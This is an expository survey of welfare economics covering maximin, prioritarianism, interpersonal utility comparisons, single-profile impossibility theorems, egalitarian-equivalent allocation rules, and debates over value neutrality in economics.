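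In the principle, Rawls measured people's positions by primary goods rather than utility. Primary goods are things useful for almost any plan of life, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that economists took some time to notice this use of primary goods. According to *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008), Rawls himself seemed to define the worst-off by utility in earlier publications.

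In the case of Ann and Ben, maximin applied to utility gives Ben most of the income because he gets less utility from it, whereas Rawls's principle gives them equal shares if income is the only primary good at stake and the total is fixed. Equal shares seem right if Ben merely has expensive tastes. But if he needs most of his money for medical treatment, an equal income leaves him with a much harder life, and an index of primary goods that leaves out health would not reflect this.

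Harsanyi thought maximin was an unreasonable rule for decisions under uncertainty. It also ranks outcomes only by how the worst-off fare, which can give extreme results. Suppose one arrangement gives everybody 10 units of income, and another gives one small group 9.9 and everybody else 1,000. Maximin ranks the first higher. Rawls replied to objections of this kind that his principle applies to a society's basic institutions, and that such choices would not arise in a society that respected his other principles. This may be true of institutions, but a Bergson-Samuelson function has to rank all allocations, including these two.

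One can also reject equal probabilities without accepting maximin. Mongin and Pivato describe a function by Gajdos and Kandil that averages the lowest utility and the sum of all utilities, which gives extra importance to the worst-off without ignoring everyone else.

### Priority without equality

On the priority view, which Parfit set out in the 1990s, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, regardless of how much others have. If Ann has 50 units and Ben has 1, destroying 49 of Ann's makes them equal and helps nobody. Someone who values equality for its own sake must say the change is better in at least one respect. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. Someone who holds the priority view can avoid it by saying that nothing about the change is good.

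Mathematically, the view adds up a concave function of each person's well-being, such as its square root. The α family in the Bergson-Samuelson section has this form whenever α is above zero. In 1952 the economist Marcus Fleming published an argument for adding that doesn't involve risk. Suppose a policy affects Ann and Ben but not Cara. Fleming held that whether it is an improvement should not depend on how well off Cara is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that this condition, together with some technical ones, lets us write social welfare as a sum of one term per person. But an egalitarian can reject the condition, because Cara's position affects how unequal the society is. The argument also does not show that the terms should be concave in well-being.

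The main difficulty for the priority view concerns risk. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, two policies each use a coin toss to decide which of two people gets the higher utility. One policy gives utilities of 81 and 9, and the other gives 64 and 25.

| | Each person's expected utility | Sum of square roots, however the coin lands |
|---|---|---|
| 81 and 9 | 45 | 12 |
| 64 and 25 | 44.5 | 13 |

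Both people prefer the first policy, but the sum of square roots is higher under the second. Defenders of the priority view, such as Matthew Adler, therefore reject the ex ante Pareto principle. They can argue that someone is certain to end up at 9 under the first policy, and that if we knew who it was, we would not tell that person to be content because the odds had been good.

This reply is strong when there are two people but weaker when only one is affected. Suppose Ann alone faces an even chance of 81 or 9, and could exchange it for an even chance of 64 or 25. She prefers to keep the first gamble, but the expected square root is 6 for the first gamble and 6.5 for the second, so she would have to switch under the priority view, even though nobody else would benefit. One could instead apply the square root to people's expected utilities, which would respect their preferences, but society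 would then no longer follow expected utility theory.

### Levels, differences and Sen's argument

These functions require different comparisons between people. The sum requires comparing differences in utility, because we have to weigh Ann's gain against Ben's loss. Maximin, when applied to utility, requires comparing levels, because we have to identify who is worse off. Harsanyi thought that most everyday comparisons concern differences, and gave the example of deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert.

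Changing the utility numbers shows what each function depends on. If we add 10 to all of Ben's numbers, every gain and loss stays the same size, so the sum is still highest at 80–20. But Ben now looks better off, so the best division under maximin moves from 20–80 to 64–36. If we square everybody's numbers, the best division under maximin is still 20–80, because squaring doesn't change who is worse off in any allocation, but the sum is now highest when Ann gets everything.

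| Function | What must be meaningful | Changes that leave the ranking as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | Differences between people | A new zero for each person; a new unit shared by all |
| Lowest utility | Levels between people | Any order-preserving relabelling applied to everyone alike |
| Product of utilities | Each person's own zero | A new unit for each person |
| Sum of square roots | Levels, differences and a shared zero | A new unit shared by all |

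Arrow's constitution cannot use any of this information, because it starts from preference orderings. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen argued that this restriction is a large part of the reason for Arrow's impossibility result. Cardinal utility alone does not help, since we could still rescale Ann's utility without changing Ben's. But maximin satisfies suitably adapted versions of Arrow's conditions if utility levels are comparable between people, and the sum of utilities satisfies them if utility differences are comparable.

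Sen also argued that imprecise comparisons can be useful. We can judge that Rome's burning reduced the total welfare of Romans, even if Nero enjoyed it, without knowing exactly how his pleasure compares with their suffering. Or suppose we know only that Ann gets between one and two times as much utility as Ben from the same income. The total is then certainly higher at 50–50 than at 100–0, but we can't tell whether it is higher at 50–50 or 80–20. Such judgements are hard to verify, as Robbins rightly said, but rough ones may be enough to rule out the worst options.

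### The ethical premise in each argument

We can find the ethical premise in a derivation by asking what a critic could reject while accepting the facts and the mathematics. Suppose a prize is worth 1 to anyone who gets it, and consider three policies. Under the first, a single coin toss decides whether Ann and Ben both win or both lose. Under the second, the toss decides which of them wins. Under the third, Ann wins for certain.

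| Rule | Both win or both lose | The toss picks one winner | Ann wins for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum of utilities | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected sum of square roots | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product of expected utilities | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |
| Expected lowest utility | ½ | 0 | 0 |

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem ranks the first two policies equally because of the ex ante Pareto principle, under which only each person's own prospects matter, not whether people fare well or badly together. It ranks the last two equally because it applies expected utility theory to society, so a fair chance has no value in itself. Diamond rejects this use of expected utility theory. The impartial observer argument introduces both judgements by treating a moral choice as a prudent choice made with equal odds of being anyone. A critic can reply that Ben, who has to live with 20 units, gains nothing from an imaginary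 observer's chance of being Ann.

The priority view agrees with the sum in this table because it depends on neither chances nor gaps between people. Its distinctive premise is that the same gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone who has less. This premise does not follow from any theorem about risk or separability. Rawls's premise is that a society must be able to justify its institutions to the people who do worst under them. His use of primary goods adds the premise that society is responsible for what people have to live on, but not for how much satisfaction they get from it.

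## Can a social welfare function be built from preference orderings alone?

Bergson and Samuelson claimed that a social welfare function needs no information about people's utilities beyond their preference orderings. Kemp and Ng (1976), in *On the Existence of Social Welfare Functions*, argued that no "reasonable" function of this kind exists. Parks (1976), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Fixed Preferences*, independently reached much the same theorem and concluded that the function must either compare people's utilities or make somebody a dictator. Most social choice theorists accepted this, and Fleurbaey and Mongin report that it became part of the official history of economics. But a function can also use only preference orderings, have no dictator, and compare people by the bundles of goods they hold.

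### A theorem about one set of tastes

Arrow's constitution is multi-profile, meaning it supplies a social ordering for every profile of individual orderings. A single-profile rule supplies a social ordering for just one profile. Three people who rank three alternatives, with ties allowed, can produce 2,197 different profiles, and Arrow's constitution must supply a social ordering for each. Samuelson argued in 1967 that Bergson's function needs only the profile that describes people's actual tastes, and that Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't apply to it.

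Kemp, Ng and Parks answered with theorems about a single profile. They couldn't use Arrow's independence condition, because it connects the social rankings for different profiles and has no effect when there is only one. They instead assumed neutrality, which requires society to rank x against y in the same way as z against w if every individual does. For example, if Ann prefers x to y and z to w, while Ben prefers y to x and w to z, then society must prefer z to w if it prefers x to y.

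Pollak (1979) stated the theorem most neatly in *Bergson-Samuelson Social Welfare Functions and the Theory of Social Choice*. The theorem assumes neutrality, weak Pareto and a profile varied enough that every possible pattern of preferences over three alternatives occurs for some three of the available alternatives. These assumptions imply that there is a dictator, someone whose strict preferences society always shares. This notion of a dictator is weaker than Arrow's because it doesn't imply that the person would still get his way if other people's tastes changed.

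A diagram is enough to prove the theorem for two people. The horizontal axis measures Ann's utility and the vertical axis measures Ben's, using any numbers that fit their orderings. Suppose that every point is an available alternative. A horizontal and a vertical line through some point x divide the diagram into four quadrants. Both people prefer every point in the upper right quadrant to x, and x to every point in the lower left, so by weak Pareto society does too.

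At every point in the lower right quadrant, Ann is better off than at x and Ben is worse off, so by neutrality society must rank all of these points the same way against x. They can't all tie with x, because they would then tie with one another, and some are better for both people than others. So society ranks either all of them above x or all of them below it.

Suppose society ranks the points in the lower right quadrant above x, as Ann does. Now take any point e in the upper left quadrant, where Ann prefers x to e and Ben prefers e to x. Society followed Ann's preference over Ben's in the lower right quadrant, so by neutrality it must do so here too and rank x above e. Ann then prevails in both quadrants where she and Ben disagree. Neutrality extends this to every other pair of points, so she is the dictator. If society had ranked the lower right quadrant below x, Ben would have been the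 dictator.

Boadway and Bruce (1984) point out in *Social Welfare Orderings* that this does not determine society's ranking when the dictator is indifferent. Society might be indifferent too, or it might adopt the other person's preference.

### What neutrality would require

In his 1977 reply, Samuelson asked what neutrality would mean for an ethical observer dividing 100 chocolates between two people. Suppose the observer thinks 99–1 is better than 100–0, where the first number is Ann's share and the second is Ben's. Moving from 100–0 to 99–1 makes Ann worse off and Ben better off. By neutrality, the observer must then approve of every other change that does the same, including a move from 100–0 to 0–100 and even one from 50–50 to 0–100. Samuelson wrote, "One need not be a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement."

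David Mayston had made the same point in a 1974 book, using an example with higher stakes. Ann is starving in one state and Ben in another. In a third, both are well fed, but each has £1 less than when the other starves. Most people would take £1 from Ann to save Ben from starvation. But letting Ann starve so that Ben can have another £1 also harms Ann and benefits Ben, so neutrality requires the same verdict on both changes.

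Pollak thought neutrality was doubtful in politics too. It implies that if a group of jurors can elect Smith as foreman when the rest are opposed, the same group can convict the defendant when the rest are opposed.

These examples are decisive against neutrality as an ethical principle, but they don't show that a function based only on orderings can avoid it. In *More on Social Welfare Functions*, Kemp and Ng (1977) retreated from claiming that neutrality was reasonable to claiming only that it "gives expression to the requirement that only individual orderings count". A function that uses only individual orderings and is not neutral would refute this claim.

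### A counterexample

Suppose Ann and Ben divide twelve loaves and twelve bottles. A bundle (x,y) contains x loaves and y bottles. Ann holds (4,9) and ranks bundles by xy. Ben holds (8,3) and ranks them by x + y.

We now ask each person what share of the whole stock would be exactly as good as the bundle he or she holds. A share λ of the stock consists of 12λ loaves and 12λ bottles. For Ann,

12λ × 12λ = 4 × 9, so λ = 0.5.

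She finds her bundle as good as six loaves and six bottles. For Ben,

12λ + 12λ = 8 + 3, so λ = 11/24, or about 0.458.

He is indifferent between his bundle and 5.5 units of each good. The rule ranks allocations by the smaller of the two shares, so this allocation scores 0.458. The table compares it with three others.

| Allocation | Ann's bundle | Ben's bundle | Ann's share | Ben's share | Smaller share |
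|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (4,9) | (8,3) | 0.5 | 0.458 | 0.458 |
| Q | (6,6) | (6,6) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R | (7,7) | (5,5) | 0.583 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| S | (5,5) | (7,7) | 0.417 | 0.583 | 0.417 |

The rule ranks P above R, as Ben does, although Ann prefers R. It also ranks P above S, as Ann does, although Ben prefers S. So neither of them is a dictator. The rule isn't neutral either, because a neutral rule would follow the same person's preference in both disagreements.

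The rule uses only orderings, so Ann's share doesn't change if we record her utility as √(xy) instead of xy. She still ranks all bundles in the same order, and the equation becomes 12λ = √36, which again gives a share of 0.5. Comparing utility numbers directly would give an answer that depends on which function we used. With xy, Ann has 36 against Ben's 11 and seems better off, but with √(xy) she has 6 and seems worse off.

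Fleurbaey and Mongin set out this function to complete a rough diagram in Samuelson's 1977 reply, following a suggestion that Elisha Pazner published in 1979. The function has a small defect. If only the person with the larger share gains, the smaller share doesn't change, so the function treats the two allocations as equally good, although the Pareto principle counts the change as an improvement. Adding the shares instead of taking the smaller one would fix this without requiring more information. Arrow himself used a sum to complete Samuelson's example in 1983. He had already discussed a construction of this kind in his book, where he noted that it would typically violate independence.

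The rule is closely related to an idea in Pazner and Schmeidler's *Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations* (1978). An allocation is egalitarian-equivalent if there is a single bundle that everyone finds as good as what they hold. Each person is then as well off, by their own preferences, as if everyone had received that bundle.

Allocation P fails this test. Ben is indifferent between his bundle and any other with eleven items. The best of these for Ann, five and a half of each good, scores only 30.25 on her formula, while her own bundle scores 36. So no single bundle leaves both of them indifferent between it and their own. Q passes because the two people's bundles are identical. It is also efficient, and it is the best allocation under the rule. In general, an allocation that maximises the smallest share is both efficient and egalitarian-equivalent.

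### The two parts of independence

If only orderings matter and there need not be a dictator, one of Arrow's other conditions must be stronger than it looks. Fleurbaey and Mongin show that the independence of irrelevant alternatives combines two restrictions. The first bans comparing utilities, by requiring the social ranking to stay the same if we renumber anyone's utilities without changing that person's ordering. The second bans using other alternatives, by requiring the social ranking of x and y to depend only on the utility numbers that people get from x and from y.

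The ban on comparing utilities and the ban on using other alternatives together imply independence. Suppose that tastes change, but everyone still ranks x against y as before. We can renumber each person's old utilities so that x and y have the same numbers as under the new tastes. The first ban ensures that this renumbering leaves the social ranking unchanged. The second ensures that the old and new social rankings of x and y agree once the numbers match, so society must rank x against y as it did before.

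| Rule | Avoids comparing utilities | Avoids using other alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| One person's ordering | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of utilities | No | Yes |
| Points system for elections | Yes | No |
| Smaller share of the total | Yes | No |

Arrow wrote that his conditions ruled out comparing people by direct measurement and also "by comparison with other alternative social states". Sen escaped Arrow's theorem by dropping the first restriction and allowing comparisons of utility. Dropping the second also works, and Fleurbaey and Mongin see no a priori reason to prefer one solution to the other.

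The bread and wine example shows what it means to use other alternatives. Suppose Ann's tastes change so that she values a bottle only with a loaf, and a loaf only with a bottle. In P she has four loaves and nine bottles, so five of the bottles are worthless to her. Her bundle is now as good to her as four of each, which is a third of the stock, and P's score falls to 0.333, below R's 0.417. But Ann still prefers R to P, and Ben still prefers P to R. The social ranking of P and R has changed although neither person's ranking of them has, which violates independence.

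This seems reasonable, because Ann's bundle in P is much less useful to her under the new tastes. We learn this from how she ranks (4,9) against bundles she doesn't hold in either allocation, such as (5,5). An observer who knew only that she prefers R to P could not tell whether P was slightly worse or much worse for her.

### Arrow's defence of independence

One of Arrow's two examples in support of the condition is an election in which a candidate dies before the ballot. He thought the choice between the surviving candidates should not depend on how voters rank the dead one. Kemp and Ng added in 1987 that if the third candidate's presence matters, it belongs in the description of the alternatives, as in "A as chairman with C around". Fleurbaey and Mongin answer that even if we describe two alternatives fully, facts about people other than which of the two they prefer may still be relevant.

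Arrow's other example is about distribution. Bread and wine have been divided in a way everyone considers fair, with wine-lovers getting more wine and abstainers more bread. Then all the wine is destroyed. Arrow asked whether the wine-lovers are now entitled to more than an equal share of the bread. He felt they were not, because "desires in conflict with reality are not entitled to consideration".

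To test the share rule on this case, suppose a wine-lover ranks bundles by x + y, an abstainer cares only about bread, and the twelve bottles are lost. If we still measure shares against twelve loaves and twelve bottles, a wine-lover with eight loaves has a share of 8/24, and an abstainer with four has 4/12. These shares are equal, so the rule would give the wine-lover twice as much bread, which is the result Arrow rejected. If we instead measure shares against the goods that still exist, each person's share is the fraction of the twelve loaves they hold, and the best division is six each.

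So the example is a good argument against comparing people by goods that nobody can have, but it doesn't support independence, because the version of the rule that gives Arrow's answer still violates independence whenever there is wine to divide. A drawback of this version is that its ranking of two allocations can depend on how much there is to share out.

A stronger argument for independence is that it lets us decide with less information. To compare two plans under majority voting, we need to know only which of them each person prefers. The share rule requires much more, since we must find out what fraction of the stock would be as good for Ann as (4,9). Collecting this extra information is a serious problem in an election with millions of voters, but less so for an economist assessing a tax, who has to estimate people's preferences over many bundles anyway.

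Without independence, the information that a social ranking uses can still be limited. Pazner proposed that the social ranking of two allocations depend only on which alternatives each person finds exactly as good as one or the other. Mayston would also allow information about the alternatives that lie between the two allocations in somebody's ordering. The share rule satisfies both conditions, so it does not depend on how Ann ranks bundles much better or much worse than those she might receive.

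Mayston also saw that orderings can contain some information about the size of gains and losses. Suppose Ann and Ben rank four alternatives, from best to worst, as follows:

| | Best | Next | Next | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | x | z | w | y |
| Ben | w | y | x | z |

Suppose also that society is indifferent between x and y. Everyone prefers w to y and x to z, so by the Pareto principle society must prefer w to z. Kemp and Ng objected that society should be indifferent between w and z because, in their view, the orderings provide the same information about this pair as about x and y. Ann prefers x to y and z to w, and Ben has the opposite preferences.

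But the information differs. In Ann's ordering, z and w lie between x and y, so she has less at stake in choosing between z and w than between x and y. In Ben's ordering, x and y lie between w and z, so he has more at stake in choosing between w and z. If their claims balance in the choice between x and y, Ben's should prevail in the choice between w and z. Mayston reached this conclusion without cardinal utilities because he compared two gaps in a person's ordering only when one lies inside the other.

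By 1967 Arrow had partly changed his mind. He wrote that his independence condition was "stricter than desirable", and that information about irrelevant alternatives might permit meaningful comparisons between people. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, is harsher. He blames the condition on the influence of logical positivism, the doctrine that a claim about the world is meaningful only if observation can test it. In his view, economists applied this doctrine to ethics without thinking, and then took Arrow's result for a disturbing paradox. Positivism may explain the ban on comparing utilities, but it doesn't explain the other half of the condition, because we can observe, at least in principle, what fraction of a stock of bread and wine Ann would accept in exchange for her bundle.

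### Mistakes on both sides

Kemp and Ng alternated between claiming that neutrality is reasonable and claiming that it follows from using only preference orderings. They gave little support for the first claim beyond neutrality's similarity to Arrow's independence condition. In 1982 they announced a proof of the second, but it assumed a form of independence, which they defended by calling it "extremely reasonable". Their argument therefore depended again on the ethical appeal of a condition that Bergson and Samuelson did not have to accept.

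Parks was more careful. He neither defended nor attacked neutrality, and tried only to derive it from Bergson's own theory. His mathematics was correct, but he misread what using only orderings means in that theory. He assumed that if only orderings count, the function W must rank utility numbers the same way after we renumber them. Boadway and Bruce make the same assumption in their version of the proof by quadrants, where they renumber Ann's and Ben's utilities to move one point to another in the same quadrant while leaving x in place.

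But Bergson and Samuelson held that W must change when the utility numbers change, to keep the ranking of allocations the same. If Ann's utility is uA = xy and Ben's is uB = x + y, the share rule takes the smaller of √uA/12 and uB/24. If Ann's utility is instead written as vA = √(xy), the rule takes the smaller of vA/12 and uB/24. The formulas for W differ, but they rank allocations the same way. Keeping W fixed produces neutrality and the dictator.

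Bergson and Samuelson were partly responsible for the misreading. In his 1947 book, Samuelson treated having a well-defined W as the same as making interpersonal comparisons of utility, although elsewhere in the book he insisted that W needed only orderings. Both men repeatedly said that welfare economics needs comparisons between people, but they seldom explained that these might be comparisons of wealth or bundles of goods. Samuelson did not even sketch a suitable function until thirty years later, and he did not show that it both used only orderings and violated neutrality, which was the point in dispute.

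Samuelson's other mistake was to rely on there being only one profile. The single-profile theorems showed that having only one set of tastes doesn't prevent a dictator if we assume neutrality. Samuelson had also said that the profile "could be any one, but it is only one". Sen pointed out in 1977 that if it could be any one, Bergson's method must be able to produce a ranking for every profile, just as Arrow's does. The real disagreement was over whether the rankings for different profiles must be related in the way independence requires.

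Samuelson was slow to see this. He ridiculed neutrality but called Arrow's conditions plausible for politics, even though the standard proof of Arrow's theorem derives a form of neutrality from them. In 1987 he rejected independence, arguing that ethical judgements about two states may properly depend on how people react to other states. But he illustrated this with a division of apples, and when there is only one good, tastes cannot vary enough for a function based on orderings to violate independence. The chocolate example has the same limitation, although it is enough to discredit neutrality.

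Samuelson was right, however, on the main question. In 1981 he complained of "quite confused rumors" that Arrow's theorem had made Bergson's function nonexistent. Two years later Arrow agreed that the rumors were confused and that the existence of such functions was not a problem. Mayston had already described the difficulty as an *embarras de richesses*, because so many functions are available. He proposed a large family of functions in which the user assigns weights along a reference path of alternatives, but he did not say what principles should determine the weights.

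### What the reference bundle decides

The share rule does compare people. It treats Ben as worse off than Ann in P because he would accept a smaller fraction of the total stock in exchange for his bundle. Nothing in either person's ordering makes this the right comparison, and a different reference bundle can reverse the rule's rankings.

Suppose we compare people by multiples of a bundle with nine loaves and one bottle. In Q each has six loaves and six bottles. Ben would be just as happy with 10.8 loaves and 1.2 bottles, but Ann, who likes a balance of the two goods, would need 18 loaves and two bottles, so Ben now counts as worse off. The best allocation gives Ann 4.5 of each good and Ben 7.5 of each, and both find their bundles as good as 13.5 loaves and 1.5 bottles. This allocation is efficient and egalitarian-equivalent, but so is the equal split. The new reference bundle also reverses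 the ranking of P and S, which now score 1.1 and 1.4.

The choice of a reference bundle is therefore an ethical judgement about whose tastes should count as a disadvantage. A lopsided bundle makes Ann look well off, because she would need a lot of it to match what she has, and the rule then takes goods from her. The total stock is a more natural choice, since it is what the two of them have to share and anyone can verify its contents. But it still favours some tastes over others, and it changes whenever production does. Using the smaller share is a separate commitment to prioritise the person who does worst by this standard.

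Fleurbaey and Mongin welcome these commitments because they provide the content that Bergson and Samuelson left out of W. Fair allocation theorists had mostly looked for the best efficient allocation, but governments usually have to choose among inefficient ones. A function that ranks all allocations can help them choose, and by 2005 Fleurbaey and François Maniquet were using such functions to study income taxes.

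Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, start from people's preferences over gambles. They rescale each person's utility so that the range from their worst to their best efficient outcome is 1, and then measure how far an alternative's average rescaled utility falls below the highest possible average. Their six axioms determine this measure except for its unit.

Suppose Ann and Ben have 100 units of income to divide, and the square-root formulas describe their choices among gambles. If each person's utility is rescaled to run from 0 at worst to 1 at best, both get the same utility from the same income, because Ann's preferences never implied that she gets twice as much utility as Ben. Average utility is highest at a 50–50 split. It is about 0.04 lower at 80–20 and 0.21 lower at 100–0. The ethical commitment in this case is to treat the full range from worst to best as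 equally important for everyone.

Neither method can reflect an advantage or disadvantage that people's preferences do not reveal. Suppose Ben has an illness that leaves him in constant pain but does not affect how he ranks bundles of bread and wine, or gambles over them. If he and a healthy person with the same preferences hold the same bundle, both methods treat them as equally well off. Someone who thinks Ben's pain gives him a stronger claim has to include health in the description of what each person receives, or compare their well-being directly.

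## Can economic analysis be kept apart from value judgements?

An economist's choice of reference bundle affects whose tastes count as a disadvantage, even though the choice seems technical. This is awkward for anyone who, like Samuelson, wants society to supply the values and economists to supply only the analysis. That division of labour relies on a distinction between making a value judgement and studying one. The German sociologist Max Weber defended this distinction in *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* (1917).

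### Making a value judgement and studying one

Weber asked researchers to keep the facts they establish apart from their own evaluations of those facts. Those facts can include other people's values. In Robbins's example, an economist can study the demand for pork without deciding whether eating it is good or bad.

Weber thought that values could be discussed. A researcher can work out which principles lie behind someone's opinions, what else those principles imply, and what would happen if the person acted on them. This may change the person's mind, for instance by showing that his goal is out of reach, but it need not. Weber's example was a syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist, whose actions are bound to fail and will even weaken the workers by provoking a reaction. Evidence of this does not refute him if he acts to stay true to his convictions rather than to win.

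Weber also did not think that wide agreement turns a value into a fact, or that a compromise is more scientific than the extremes. An economist who recommends 50–50 because it lies between 80–20 and 20–80 has made a value judgement.

Samuelson took the same approach to welfare functions. Anyone can check that if W is the product of Ann's and Ben's utilities, the best division of the 100 units is 50–50, and even someone who finds the product rule absurd must still accept that result. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) applies this method to health policy. It compares the sum of people's welfare with a function that depends only on the welfare of the person at a chosen position in the distribution, such as the median. Suppose one policy gives three patients 1, 2 and 12 extra years of good health, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The first policy has the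 higher sum (15 years against 12), but the second has the higher median (4 years against 2). An analyst can report both results without endorsing either function.

The distinction also helps to sort out disagreements about policy. Atkinson's *Economics as a Moral Science* (2009) gives the example of a 2 per cent tax on fish sales in France, meant to compensate fishermen for higher diesel prices. One critic might say that the fishermen will bear the tax themselves, and another that they have no special claim to help. Evidence about fish prices can show who bears the tax, but not whether fishermen deserve priority.

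### Four positions on neutrality

Weber's distinction does not settle how often economists make value judgements in their work, or whether they should. Mongin's *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* (2006) compares four answers. Their defenders include G. C. Archibald, a follower of Robbins at the London School of Economics, the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, and economists mentioned earlier.

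| Position | Claim about economists' professional work | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong neutrality | Economists should never make value judgements | Robbins, Archibald |
| Weak neutrality | They may make some, which are few, easy to spot and separable from the facts | Bergson, Samuelson, Little |
| Weak non-neutrality | They may make many, some of them hard to spot or to separate from the facts | Mongin |
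| Strong non-neutrality | Value judgements run through all of it | Myrdal |

Robbins defended strong neutrality by pointing to the logical gap between "is" and "ought". Mongin replies that economists mostly evaluate policies, saying that one is better than another, rather than prescribe what society ought to adopt. That reply is not decisive, since one can also doubt whether facts alone ever imply "better". His stronger reply is that evaluations need not be ethical. An economist who calls a choice rational is evaluating it, so removing ethics from economics would not remove values. Robbins could have extended his ban to every kind of evaluation, but then economists would have had to stop calling choices rational or use the word without its evaluative meaning.

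Myrdal held that "a disinterested social science has never existed" and never could, because values determine which questions researchers ask and what their concepts mean. He wanted researchers to state those values openly. Mongin answers that somebody can investigate income inequality in France without thinking it good or bad. Choosing the topic shows at most that the researcher finds it worth studying. Many of the things economists count, such as tons of cement or supermarkets, also involve no evaluation. Mongin adds the example of the unemployment figures in A. W. Phillips's famous 1958 paper. As far as Mongin knows, critics have called these figures poor but not value-laden. This example is less convincing than cement, because a statistician has to decide whether to count people who have given up looking for work, and the answer may depend on why unemployment matters. But a few doubtful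 cases do not support Myrdal's claim about all social science.

Weak neutrality is more plausible. Bergson, Samuelson and Little accepted that they made value judgements, but thought they could list them. The list included the Pareto principle, a view about comparing people's satisfactions, and a broad commitment to equality. They regarded everything else as analysis. The tax on Ann's earnings seems to fit this view well, with α as the only value judgement in the calculation. Mongin calls this view the "containment claim" and rejects all three parts of it. He thinks the value judgements are numerous, often hard to find, and sometimes inseparable from statements of fact.

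### Words that describe and evaluate

Philosophers call words "thick" if they both describe and evaluate. A standard example is "courageous", since calling someone courageous describes her behaviour and praises her for it. Mongin argues that economics is full of such words.

One of Mongin's examples is "poverty". Suppose one economist says that people who have enough food, basic schooling and health care, but can afford nothing more, are not living in poverty, and another says that they are. Mongin holds that the two disagree about the facts because they disagree about how bad such a life is, so nobody can settle the factual question without discussing the evaluation.

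This seems only partly right. The two economists could agree about everything these people eat, earn and own, and differ only over whether to call it poverty. They could then drop the word and report how many people live on less than two dollars a day, which is a factual matter once they agree how to measure it. But they would still need a value judgement to explain why the line is at two dollars and not four, or why a government should care how many people fall below it.

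The word "efficient" causes more trouble in welfare economics. "Competitive markets are efficient" can be a theorem, but most listeners will also take it as praise. Similarly, calling 100–0 efficient and 45–45 inefficient is correct, but it makes 100–0 sound preferable.

"Just" and "rational" also both describe and evaluate. When economists call one distribution more just than another, they often imply that it is closer to equality. When they call preferences irrational, they usually mean that the preferences are inconsistent, but they are also criticising them. In his paper on the general welfare, Manski recommends writing out rival meanings of "equity" as separate welfare functions. He expects this to clarify the concept but not to end the disagreement.

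A more drastic remedy is to give up the loaded words. According to Drakopoulos (2023), in *Value Judgements, Positivism and Utility Comparisons in Economics*, Pareto replaced "utility" with his own term, "ophelimity", because he wanted a word without philosophical associations. Weber wanted to drop "adaptation". He pointed out that the few Native Americans around Salt Lake were as well adapted to the area as the many Mormons who came later. One person might admire what the Mormons built and another might prefer the earlier way of life, and the word only obscures that difference. Weber was equally suspicious of "progress", but Mongin objects that banning it would destroy a lot of interesting work by historians. A replacement word also stops being neutral once people start using it as praise.

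### Values in numbers and methods

Value judgements can also enter through the choice of a discount rate. Atkinson notes that Robert Lucas, in his 1987 estimates of the cost of business cycles, discounted future utility at 5 per cent a year. At that rate, utility 17 years from now counts for less than half as much as utility today. At 0.5 per cent, it would count for 92 per cent as much. In 1928, Frank Ramsey called any discounting of future utility "ethically indefensible". A reader who checked only whether Lucas added up utilities or used maximin would miss this judgement.

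Baujard (2022), in *Ethics and technique in welfare economics*, questions the usual assumption that economists first choose an ethical theory of well-being and then measure it without making further value judgements. If the measure does not match the theory, a policy can raise measured welfare while lowering the well-being the analyst meant to promote.

The earlier example of the park, with incomes of 100 and 25, shows how. Suppose the park would still add 1 to the richer person's utility but would now add 1.5 to the poorer person's. The richer person would again pay up to 19 units for it, and the poorer person only 12.75. An analyst may honestly say he wants the largest total utility, but if he measures it by willingness to pay, he will put the park in the wrong place by his own standard, because he has in effect adopted a different ethical premise that gives the richer person's utility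 more weight.

Economists may also add their own values when they reconstruct somebody else's. Weber thought a researcher could describe the outlook of a typical trade unionist without sharing any of it. But Mongin points out that people's opinions contain gaps and contradictions, and that logic can show two beliefs conflict but not which to drop. The researcher may fill the gaps with what he himself finds reasonable. Mongin thinks Arrow did this when he attributed the independence condition to Bergson. An economist who builds a complete W from a minister's scattered remarks about taxes and hospitals runs the same risk.

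Economists often reply that they take other people's ends as given and study only the means. Mongin thinks this misdescribes their work, which is largely about trade-offs between ends. In the 1960s, for example, Milton Friedman recommended that central banks increase the money supply by a fixed percentage each year. Some of the debate was about how to do this, but most was about whether the rule was a good one, which meant weighing the damage from lasting inflation against a temporary gain in jobs. An economist could state the weights and make the recommendation conditional on them. But Friedman was arguing for the rule itself, and Mongin is glad that concern about neutrality didn't stop him.

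### Is the Pareto principle a value judgement?

The Pareto principle was the least controversial item on the weak neutralists' list, so it is a good test of how well they separated values from facts. The principle takes us from "Ann and Ben both prefer 50–50 to 45–45", which reports their preferences, to "50–50 is better than 45–45", which evaluates the two divisions. Bergson and Samuelson separated reports of preferences from evaluations in this way, and most economists still do.

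In 1959 Archibald argued that welfare economics could do without value judgements and be as factual as the theory of unemployment. He took the claim that state X is Pareto-superior to state Y to mean only that everybody would choose X over Y if offered the choice. This is a prediction that observation could in principle refute.

Mongin objects that the subject is interesting for its evaluations rather than its predictions. One example is the theorem that a competitive market leads to an efficient allocation. If "efficient" only predicts what people would choose, the theorem gives us at best a roundabout way to test whether a market is in competitive equilibrium, and there are more direct tests. People care about the theorem because they think it counts in favour of markets, and that requires an evaluation. Archibald could allow both readings, with the predictive one inside economics and the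 evaluative one outside it, but he would still not have removed the evaluation.

People's choices can also be inconsistent. Suppose Ben saves a lot for his pension when his employer enrols him automatically, but very little when he has to sign up himself. We can't tell from his choices alone which arrangement makes him better off. *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (2025) argues that theorists must state the values they use to answer such questions. It warns that defining a person's welfare in advance may conflict with respect for his own judgement. It proposes a weaker form of that respect, called "consumer autonomy", that allows errors to be corrected. So even saying that a change makes Ben better off may depend on a value judgement.

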